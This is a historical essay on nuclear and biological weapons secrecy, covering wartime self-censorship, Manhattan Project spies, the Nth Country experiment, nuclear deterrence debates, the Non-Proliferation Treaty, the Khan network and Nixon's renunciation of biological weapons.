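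American self-censorship became general in June 1940, after the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had not realised that their work bore on fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the others among a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The German army's advance through France made scientists more willing to accept the scheme. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

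In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and that nobody was citing his own discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. From this silence he concluded that the Americans must have a nuclear programme (Wellerstein, 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*), and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, but Flerov's inference was only part of the reason, because spies were also reporting on the British and American work.

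German scientists could have drawn the same inference but apparently did not. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remarked on the gap in the journals while the British held him captive in 1945. In February of that year, the FBI reported that German intelligence had sent basic questions about heavy water and laboratory safety to an agent whom the FBI secretly controlled. Wellerstein concludes that the leading German scientists knew very little about the Allied project, partly because they assumed that nobody could be ahead of them.

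### Spies in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, turned the physicists' voluntary restraint into a bureaucracy. His methods included background checks, code names, deliberate misinformation and compartmentalisation, under which workers learned only what their job required, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at keeping the project from the press, allied nations and legislators than at catching spies. Hiding it from legislators was deliberate, because Congress might have shut it down.

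Security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but they caught no spies there. The Los Alamos spies escaped notice for the first five years of the atomic age (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team and worked for the Soviet Union. According to *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books, he was better informed than most of his colleagues because Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific leader, drew him into discussions on every aspect of the work. Compartmentalisation could not apply to the few people, including Fuchs, who had to make the parts fit together.

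Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to pass secrets to the Soviets. Half a century later he said that he had been thinking of the balance of power. Wellerstein suspects that this was partly a later rationalisation and that ego played a large role. If Hall's account is honest, he accepted the argument that a monopoly is dangerous and took it upon himself to choose Stalin as the second holder. Neither Hall nor Fuchs seems to have wanted mass harm, so a search for malicious people would have missed them both. A search for divided loyalties had a better chance of finding Fuchs, who had been an active communist as a student in Germany.

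### Bohr's openness and the Baruch Plan

Niels Bohr, who had advised the scientists at Los Alamos, argued in 1944 that secrecy would fail and do harm in the meantime. No state could monopolise facts of nature, so the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb. If it discovered that its wartime allies had hidden theirs, it would conclude that they meant to use the weapon against it. Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin that the project existed, without revealing the engineering details, and to propose joint control before anyone had bombs to give up. He hoped that countries would eventually become open enough for others to check that they were not secretly arming.

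Bohr put his case to Churchill and Roosevelt that year and persuaded neither of them to act on it. Wellerstein calls Bohr's proposals perhaps "naively idealistic" and thinks Bohr was a terrible ambassador for them. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have revealed little, but it might also have achieved little, because he would hardly have seen it as a great act of trust.

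The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the State Department in March 1946 by a panel of advisers that included Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. The panel doubted that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on bombs, because nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much the same mines and plants. The plants would be spread over many countries, and a government that wanted a bomb would have to seize those on its territory. The seizure would warn other countries and give them time to form a coalition against that government before it had a weapon. The plan assumed that scientists everywhere would know the physics, and relied on control of the material.

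President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it went no further. From Moscow's point of view, the plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and give up its project while the United States still had the bomb. The Americans would also still know how to build more bombs after dismantling the ones they had.

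Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, introducing the discussion of Wellerstein's book, thinks Soviet support was very unlikely, given Stalin's paranoia and the determination of Soviet scientists to match the Americans. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, in the same discussion, object that Wellerstein does not explain why he assumes no workable system was possible. They also argue that trying to keep the bomb secret helped to worsen relations with the Soviet Union, and so contributed to the hostility that was supposed to justify the secrecy. That is plausible, but Stalin had begun his programme while the two countries were allies, which suggests that better relations alone would not have stopped it.

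### Information that is secret from birth

Congress chose national control after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had hardened opinion in Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a new legal category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and on using that material to generate power. Unlike most government secrets, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, so a private citizen who works out a weapon design at home has created a government secret. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls this power over private work constitutionally questionable and reports that the government last used it in 2001.

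The government also had reasons to publish some of the science behind the weapon it was trying to keep secret. It released the Smyth Report within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, partly so that people would not demand more information. The report emphasised the physics because the engineering was more sensitive. A Russian edition was available by late 1946. From 1954 the United States promoted nuclear power abroad, and the research it declassified for a 1955 conference in Geneva helped fill sixteen volumes of proceedings.

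Secrecy also protected officials. Sudha Setty, a legal scholar who took part in the discussion of Wellerstein's book, argues that the government used secrecy to cover up failures at nuclear sites that greatly harmed people and the environment. Such cover-ups are weaker evidence of state misuse than a deliberate attack would be, but they support Tabarrok's point that secrecy makes a government's errors harder to correct.

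### How much time secrecy bought against the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, American intelligence had circulated a report repeating the CIA's forecast that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. CIA analysts had warned that such long-range estimates were at best educated guesswork. On 9 September, the CIA's director told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, which turned out to come from the test (Burr 2019).

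The forecast was a guess made with poor information, so the four years between its most probable date for a Soviet bomb and the actual date do not measure how much the spies gave away. Some of that information pointed towards a late date. An earlier version of the forecast, Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The error still mattered, because a government that expects its monopoly to last four more years has less reason to make concessions to a rival, even if that rival will have a bomb within days.

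Fuchs and the other spies gave the Soviets a reasonably complete account of how the plutonium bomb worked. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the information and repeated the work independently, so Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much time the spying saved them. Lebovic and Mistry read his book as showing that the spies did not speed up the Soviet bomb by much, if at all. Even complete plans would have left much work to do. The historian Michael Gordin notes that Soviet glue, washers and solder differed from the American ones, so Soviet engineers had to find out how their own materials behaved.

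Much of the Soviet delay had nothing to do with secrecy. During the war Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, complained to Stalin's secret police chief that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" despite major improvement in 1943 and 1944. He already had intelligence from the West, and he asked for an effort worthy of a great power.

The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, so secrecy after the war could have gained at most four years. The real gain was probably much smaller, since the Soviets would have needed several years to build reactors and processing plants even if the Americans had published everything. The bombing had also revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb could work. Groves would have replied that secrecy was meant only to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, not to deny it to them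 for ever. By that standard it may have succeeded a little against the Soviet Union and rather more against Germany, which had worse spies and less interest in what its enemies were doing.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California set out to learn whether a country with a few good physicists and no access to secrets could design a bomb. Analysts called the next state to acquire nuclear weapons the "Nth country". The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of the three had worked on weapons before.

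According to the National Security Archive (2025), the rules limited the physicists to unclassified publications, computers and other unclassified technical help. They had to communicate with the committee overseeing them in writing, so that nobody's facial expressions could give them a hint. They also needed security clearances, because anything they invented would be classified immediately.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took three, but the team worked part-time, so the total was about three person-years. They finished in the spring of 1967 with a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. The laboratory's experts judged that the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The team might have finished sooner with an easier kind of bomb, but they chose a more difficult one partly for its scientific interest. Two official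 reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about speed.

The result is strong evidence that keeping designs secret cannot stop a reasonably capable state, but weaker evidence about anyone else. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the laboratory's James Frank suggested that they could not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three had a research library and computers. Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they never had to build one. Frank doubted that a few stolen pages could convey the understanding that a weapons programme needs, much of which is tacit.

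### The Progressive case

The second test of secrecy concerned the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. Howard Morland, a journalist who opposed nuclear weapons, pieced together the principle of its design, mostly from encyclopedias and other public sources. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, prepared to publish his article. Its editors hoped the government would try to censor them and so draw attention to their campaign against secrecy. The Department of Energy offered to remove the sensitive parts, and the government then sued to block publication.

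To win, the government had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, which confirmed that Morland was on the right track. It also could not establish how much of his information was already public, and a frustrated Justice Department lawyer admitted that "nobody could know." The government abandoned the case before an appeal court could rule, and the article appeared that November. Jonathan Hunt, another participant in the discussion of Wellerstein's book, writes incorrectly that an appeal court struck down the concept of restricted data. The Department of Energy still uses the category to withhold most of the Nth Country report.

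The government lost control of the information, but probably not to anyone who could use it. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, and the Nth Country physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Morland's article could therefore help only a state that already had a nuclear programme. It better illustrates how hard it is to censor information that people can assemble from public sources than what happens when a terrorist obtains it.

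### Fissile material as the bottleneck

If three physicists could design a bomb from library books in the 1960s, something other than secret designs must have kept the bomb from terrorists since then. The usual explanation is that fissile material is hard to get. Wellerstein says that producing it is most of the work of making a nuclear weapon, and the National Security Archive calls access to it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nth Country report estimated that a complex for producing plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in the dollars of the time. A modest state could afford that. The report also estimated a staff of several hundred, and a terrorist group could hardly hide an operation that large.

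But making the material also takes knowledge, so the two are not separate barriers. The Smyth Report left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the production plants. Groves, who tried to monopolise the world's uranium as well as the information, believed that other countries would need a long time to reinvent these techniques. Stolen designs for uranium centrifuges later became the main product of an international black market, which would make little sense if only the material mattered.

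The absence of a terrorist bomb is also weak evidence about how useful it is to keep designs secret. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had enough material for a bomb, so none has reached the point where ignorance of weapon design would stop it. Selden thought that a group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. For a group that had stolen the material, design and construction would be the only obstacles left. Secrecy about designs may therefore hinder terrorists more than it hinders governments. A government can hire three physicists and wait three years, but a small group in hiding may have neither the physicists nor the time.

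## Nuclear deterrence between states and the Khan network

Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, nuclear-armed governments have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation to stop one another from using their weapons. Nuclear deterrence is the best-known example supporting the counter-coalition argument and its premise that only a holder of a dangerous capability can resist another holder.

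### One holder, then several

The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so when no other country had them. It destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) observes that nobody has used the weapons when two or more states had them. He also thinks nuclear threats worked better when only the United States had the weapons. For example, President Truman's threats may have helped to get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946.

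But fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States dropped no more atomic bombs in war during the four years after Nagasaki, when no other country had them. Some senior officers wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book written as a debate with Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan quotes a top-secret report from September 1945 in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that the country could not afford to let an enemy strike first. Truman rejected preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger, largely on moral and domestic political grounds. In April 1950 a paper for the National Security Council added the military objection that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia after an atomic attack.

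The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but this argument was about its non-nuclear forces. A country with few or no nuclear weapons could therefore still threaten one that had many. Japan could not make such a threat in August 1945 because it had all but lost the war. The American nuclear monopoly also failed to deter some actions short of war, such as Stalin's blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

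Two episodes involving China fit the counter-coalition argument better. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could destroy China's nuclear sites before China had a bomb. Moscow refused American requests to cooperate, and Sagan says fear of Soviet retaliation was a key reason for dropping the idea. If so, the Soviet Union, a nuclear power, protected China when it had no bomb, even though the two were already on bad terms. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered a similar attack on China, and Sagan thinks an American nuclear alert helped to dissuade it. The second case is weaker because historians have since connected the alert mainly with President Nixon's efforts to end the Vietnam War.

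### When a threat of punishment works

Besides attribution, deterrence by punishment requires an attacker who values something the victim can destroy. The attacker must also believe the threat, so the victim needs the will to retaliate and weapons that would survive a first strike. Each side must also control its forces, because no threat can prevent a launch its leaders did not order.

The first two conditions usually hold between governments. Radar and satellites can show where a missile came from, and Waltz argues that even reckless rulers want a country left to rule. He cites Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped goading Britain when it seemed Britain might send troops. Such rulers can be deterred without calculating precisely, as long as they care about what they could lose.

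Credibility is harder to achieve. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation for fairly minor provocations. That spring, communist forces in Vietnam besieged and captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu anyway. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons are useful to a state for protecting its own territory, but not for getting most of what it wants from other states.

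Making a deterrent more credible can also make it harder to control. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack will want to be able to fire them at short notice, which makes it easier to fire them by mistake. Waltz therefore adds the requirement that a deterrent force be able to survive without firing early in response to what may be a false alarm.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the bomb

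Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is better than either no spread or rapid spread. Leaders start conventional wars because they misjudge their chances and expect to suffer only limited damage if they lose. In a nuclear war they could lose several cities, and it hardly matters whether the enemy can destroy two or ten. Even a small arsenal can therefore deter an attack. A poor country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and an attacker would have to destroy every real one. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

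Waltz also considered countries where governments often fall. He could not see whom rival factions would aim nuclear weapons at, and thought that if a faction did fire them at home, the result would be a national tragedy, not an international one. He accepted that a small nuclear state might use its weapons one day, but he expected the great powers to stay out of the conflict and the world to survive. His argument is much more reassuring about world war than about mass harm, since a single bomb on a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

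Sagan replies that the large military organisations that handle nuclear weapons have their own routines and interests and do not reliably do what is rational for the country. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs advocated deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. President Eisenhower rejected such ideas, partly because he could not see what the victors would do with a ruined continent. The US Navy's leaders resisted putting ballistic missiles on submarines because they preferred to spend the money on traditional programmes, although missile submarines became the part of the arsenal least vulnerable to attack. In both cases civilians prevailed. Sagan doubts that they would in countries where the army runs the government or could easily overthrow it.

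He found similar problems with safety. During the Cuban crisis, officers at an air force base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without permission, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On 28 October, a radar operator ran a test tape that led air defence officers to believe a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida.

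Most of Sagan's evidence is American, partly because more American records are available. He considers the United States a hard test for his theory, since its armed forces are professional and under firm civilian control, and he expects other countries to do worse. But he concedes that new nuclear states benefit from having smaller and simpler arsenals, and recommends that the United States and Russia copy the new states that keep few weapons, store the parts separately and put civilians in charge of the warheads. He and Waltz agree that a small arsenal can be safer than a large one on alert, but disagree about whether the people in charge will manage it well.

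### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, American forces hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba forced B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In recollections published by the National Security Archive, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, said that an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, after which nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. Popular accounts credit Arkhipov with stopping a launch, but he played down his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing.

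On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. False alarms were common, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

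These episodes do not settle the debate, because Waltz's side can say that fear of nuclear war made people careful, and Sagan's side can say that the world was lucky in who happened to be on duty. The absence of nuclear war does not settle it either. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair, because a single disaster would prove Sagan right, whereas Waltz is right only if deterrence works every time.

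For 77 years, more than one state has had nuclear weapons, and there has been no nuclear war. A run of that length would have a probability of about 93 per cent if the chance of nuclear war were one in a thousand each year, and about 46 per cent if it were one in a hundred. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the smaller risk. The four years of American monopoly after Nagasaki also passed without nuclear war, but that would have been slightly more likely than not even if the yearly chance had been 15 per cent.

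The record also comes mostly from the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no disputed border. India and Pakistan have one in Kashmir, and they fought there in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. The fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would have predicted, but he also thought that nuclear states would not want to fight each other at all.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most governments have preferred to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). It concentrates control by recognising only five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise to forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, the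 treaty entitles them to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament.

The treaty restricts weapons and material much more than knowledge. Waltz cited an estimate that more than forty countries could make a bomb around 1980, when by his count seven had made one.

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. In 2026 there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991.

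It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. Waltz gave most of the credit to the countries themselves, many of which felt safe enough without a bomb or had the protection of an ally. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the gap between his number and today's does not measure what the treaty achieved. But the small number of nuclear states shows that governments often choose not to use dangerous knowledge they have. This is less reassuring about terrorists, who do not have the same reasons to hold back.

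Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document (Kimball, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause. Delegates could not agree on a paragraph saying that Iran had broken its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural text. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) puts more of the blame on the United States for insisting on the references to Iran, and also criticizes the five nuclear-armed members for refusing to compromise. The conference's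 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

That may be too gloomy. The treaty remains in force even when a conference fails to agree on a document. Because these conferences work by consensus, a few objectors can block a text that nearly everyone supports. Members leaving the treaty would be more serious.

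### Would a government give terrorists a bomb?

Even if the threat of retaliation does not deter terrorists, it may deter the governments whose fissile material they would need. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) ask whether a government could supply a bomb and stay anonymous. They argue that giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only for a government that expects to escape blame, because one that did not care about retaliation could attack directly.

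No terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press studied conventional attacks. Their data covered over 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators found the culprits more often when more people died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives the rates as 40 per cent for attacks that killed no more than four people and 73 per cent for those that killed over 100. *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), Lieber and Press's summary of their article, gives a rate of 97 per cent (36 out of 37) for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country.

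Investigators would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, because a government would trust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and most such groups have one or two sponsors. In 2013 they counted only one sponsor of terrorism, Pakistan, that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), their Belfer Center policy brief, argues that investigators usually identify terrorists through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. This is its answer to officials, who often worry that they could not match a bomb's debris to the reactor or plant that made its material.

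The 97 per cent figure comes from only 37 attacks, so it is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14 per cent. That might still deter most governments, since few would accept a large chance of destruction for a small chance of staying anonymous. A bigger limitation is that the figure covers only victims with powerful intelligence services or powerful allies. A government planning to attack a weaker country would have less to fear.

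Lieber and Press's argument also depends on few governments having nuclear weapons, because that is partly what makes a bomb easy to trace to its source. If nuclear weapons spread gradually, as Waltz recommended, and some of the new holders sponsored terrorists, there would be more suspects and the threat of punishment would be weaker. The spread of nuclear weapons might make governments more careful with each other but also make secret help to terrorists harder to deter.

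The Center for Arms Control thinks theft is a more realistic danger than a deliberate handover, which it accepts is unlikely. In 2013 it put the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kilograms, a tiny fraction of which would be enough for a crude bomb, and it worried about security in Russia and Pakistan. The statistical study *Atoms for Terror* (2013) argues that a country becomes more vulnerable to nuclear and radiological terrorism as its nuclear programme grows. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds Lieber and Press persuasive but notes that they assume the material would come from a state, when it could instead come from an individual such as Abdul Qadeer Khan.

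### The Khan network

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam from 1972 for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that uses centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs, knowing which companies made the parts, and Pakistan soon gave him his own laboratory. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

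The suppliers Khan had used for Pakistan later helped him sell to other countries. Iran began buying centrifuge designs and parts in 1987. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to the 2006 memoir of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Libya, the most ambitious customer, began ordering equipment for an entire enrichment plant in 1997 and also received drawings of a nuclear warhead. Middlemen made or shipped parts in several countries, including Malaysia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

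The network ran for about sixteen years. American and British intelligence agencies penetrated it and watched it for some of that time before acting. In October 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya diverted to an Italian port, where inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts. That December Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme and handed over documents and equipment that confirmed Khan's role. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without the government's permission. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

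How much the Pakistani state knew is still in dispute. The official account, that Khan acted alone, is hardest to believe in the case of North Korea. The army guarded his laboratory, and Pakistan was buying North Korean missile technology during the same period. In 2008 Khan said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, which the government denied. He had reason to shift the blame, but Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly before he died in 2021. The sales to Libya look more like private business, because the network made many of the parts outside Pakistan.

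If Pakistan's government approved any of the sales, the threat of punishment did not deter it from spreading the means to make a bomb. Otherwise, an insider ran an export business for years from one of the country's most closely guarded laboratories. The sales were eventually traced to their source, but hardly any punishment followed. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and named it a major non-NATO ally within months of Khan's confession.

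Khan's case is consistent with Lieber and Press's argument, because his known customers were governments and he sold them equipment, not finished bombs. In 2013, a reader of their summary suggested that a government caught supplying terrorists could blame a small part of its own security forces. Press replied that no sensible leader would stake his life on his enemies' mercy. He accepted that a rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if a regime collapsed, but said their article had assessed only deliberate transfers. Musharraf's government did blame Khan alone, and other governments did not pursue the matter, though they would probably have been less lenient if someone had destroyed a city.

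Leah quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who asks whether leaders would do more to prevent theft if they expected to be held responsible even for stolen weapons. Such a threat could give governments a reason to watch their own insiders. But it could also give a government that has lost a bomb a reason to keep quiet, even though an early warning might be the only way to find the bomb in time.

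## The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes

In November 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, something it has never done with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The American decision tests the counter-coalition argument's premise that an actor without a dangerous capability can neither threaten nor defend against one that has it. The Soviet programme shows what a government may do with such a capability when outsiders cannot check.

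### The American programme and Nixon's review

The United States began its programme during the Second World War. By 1969 the Army had produced weapons based on anthrax and on Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a viral disease that can inflame the brain. It had also produced fungi that attack rice and wheat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against the programme for years, says in PBS's *Plague War* that it cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff at sites around the country.

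Few of the people who were supposed to oversee the American programme knew much about it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), the record of a closed hearing that April, begins with its chairman, William Fulbright, admitting that he knew very little about the subject. Meselson told the senators that the weapons had never received the farsighted analysis they deserved, partly because secrecy had shielded them from congressional scrutiny. Public interest had grown after about 6,000 sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah in March 1968, apparently from nerve gas.

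The same month as the hearing, the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then recommended a full study to President Nixon, according to summaries of declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group submitted the study, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 10 November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making germ weapons.

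Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He kept the country's chemical weapons but promised not to use them first.

The announcement left open what would happen to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson, aged 94, describes three positions within the government. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins. Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and Kissinger recommended the same, perhaps to avoid a fight with Laird. The State Department wanted to give them all up. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper that repeated a newspaper's point that a president who had renounced germs would look foolish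 if he accepted botulism. Kissinger later told him that this point was the only part of the paper Nixon cared about. In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins.

Meselson could reach Kissinger because the two had been neighbours at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same kitchen. They ran into each other at Boston airport after Kissinger's appointment, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Because control was concentrated, one signature could end a national weapons programme, but a great deal also depended on personal connections.

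In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that a CIA officer had kept a stock of shellfish toxin despite President Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The amount was tiny compared with the stockpile the Army had destroyed, but nobody outside the agency had known about it for five years.

### Why a nuclear power might not want germ weapons

Meselson formed his main argument in 1963, when he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, as a consultant to the US arms control agency. When he asked a colonel about a tall building with fake windows, the colonel said the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

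Meselson thought the best reason not to develop biological weapons was that they were cheap. He asks what would happen if a hydrogen bomb cost a dollar. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it benefited from mass destruction being expensive. Introducing what he calls a "super cheap strategic weapon" would give it little that it didn't already have, but would give weaker countries a great deal.

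Meselson also said that American policy on chemical and biological weapons could only stimulate other countries to develop their own (The Harvard Crimson, *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation*, 1966). *CB weapons*, his essay addressed mainly to nuclear powers and their allies, argues that these countries' policies would probably determine what role the weapons played, because only they were known to have substantial stocks.

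This argument holds only if the United States could deter a germ attack without germ weapons, which it could do by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When Nixon's speechwriter William Safire asked him about keeping a few germ weapons as a deterrent, Nixon replied, by Safire's account, that if anybody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em."

Defence does not require a stock of weapons either. The Soviet institute that worked on anthrax as a weapon also developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and recorded animal deaths from the disease fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. But a country with no interest in weapons could have developed the same vaccine, because anthrax occurs naturally. It is less clear whether this holds for a deliberately altered pathogen, which the defenders may never have seen.

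The threat of nuclear retaliation is least believable against a small attack. If germs made a few hundred soldiers ill, a president would probably not destroy a city in return. But germ weapons would be a poor way to deter such attacks. They take days to work, and Meselson told the Senate that planners therefore generally considered them for strategic use and not for the battlefield. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* gives three reasons why biological weapons deter poorly: their effects are uncertain, defences exist, and they depend on secrecy and surprise. A government has to reveal a weapon for it to deter anyone, but an enemy who knows which disease to expect can prepare for it.

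Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons fits this reasoning. Nerve gas acts within minutes, and an army that expects it has to fight in masks and heavy suits. If only one side has gas, only its enemy has to fight this way. Retaliating with gas can remove that advantage without starting a nuclear war, so the premise that deterrence requires the same kind of weapon is more convincing for a battlefield than for an attack on a city.

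The argument also depends on a country having nuclear weapons or an ally that does. A poor country with neither might think that germs were the only mass threat it could make. Meselson therefore concludes only that the countries best able to develop germ weapons have the least reason to, which leaves open whether other countries need them as a deterrent.

It is less clear how much a superpower's research helps poorer actors. Meselson himself says that biological weapons are cheap only compared with nuclear ones, and that nobody has developed them successfully without a massive effort. If so, a terrorist group could hardly have copied the programme at Fort Detrick. But a superpower can do the expensive experiments once and show everyone else that the weapons work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

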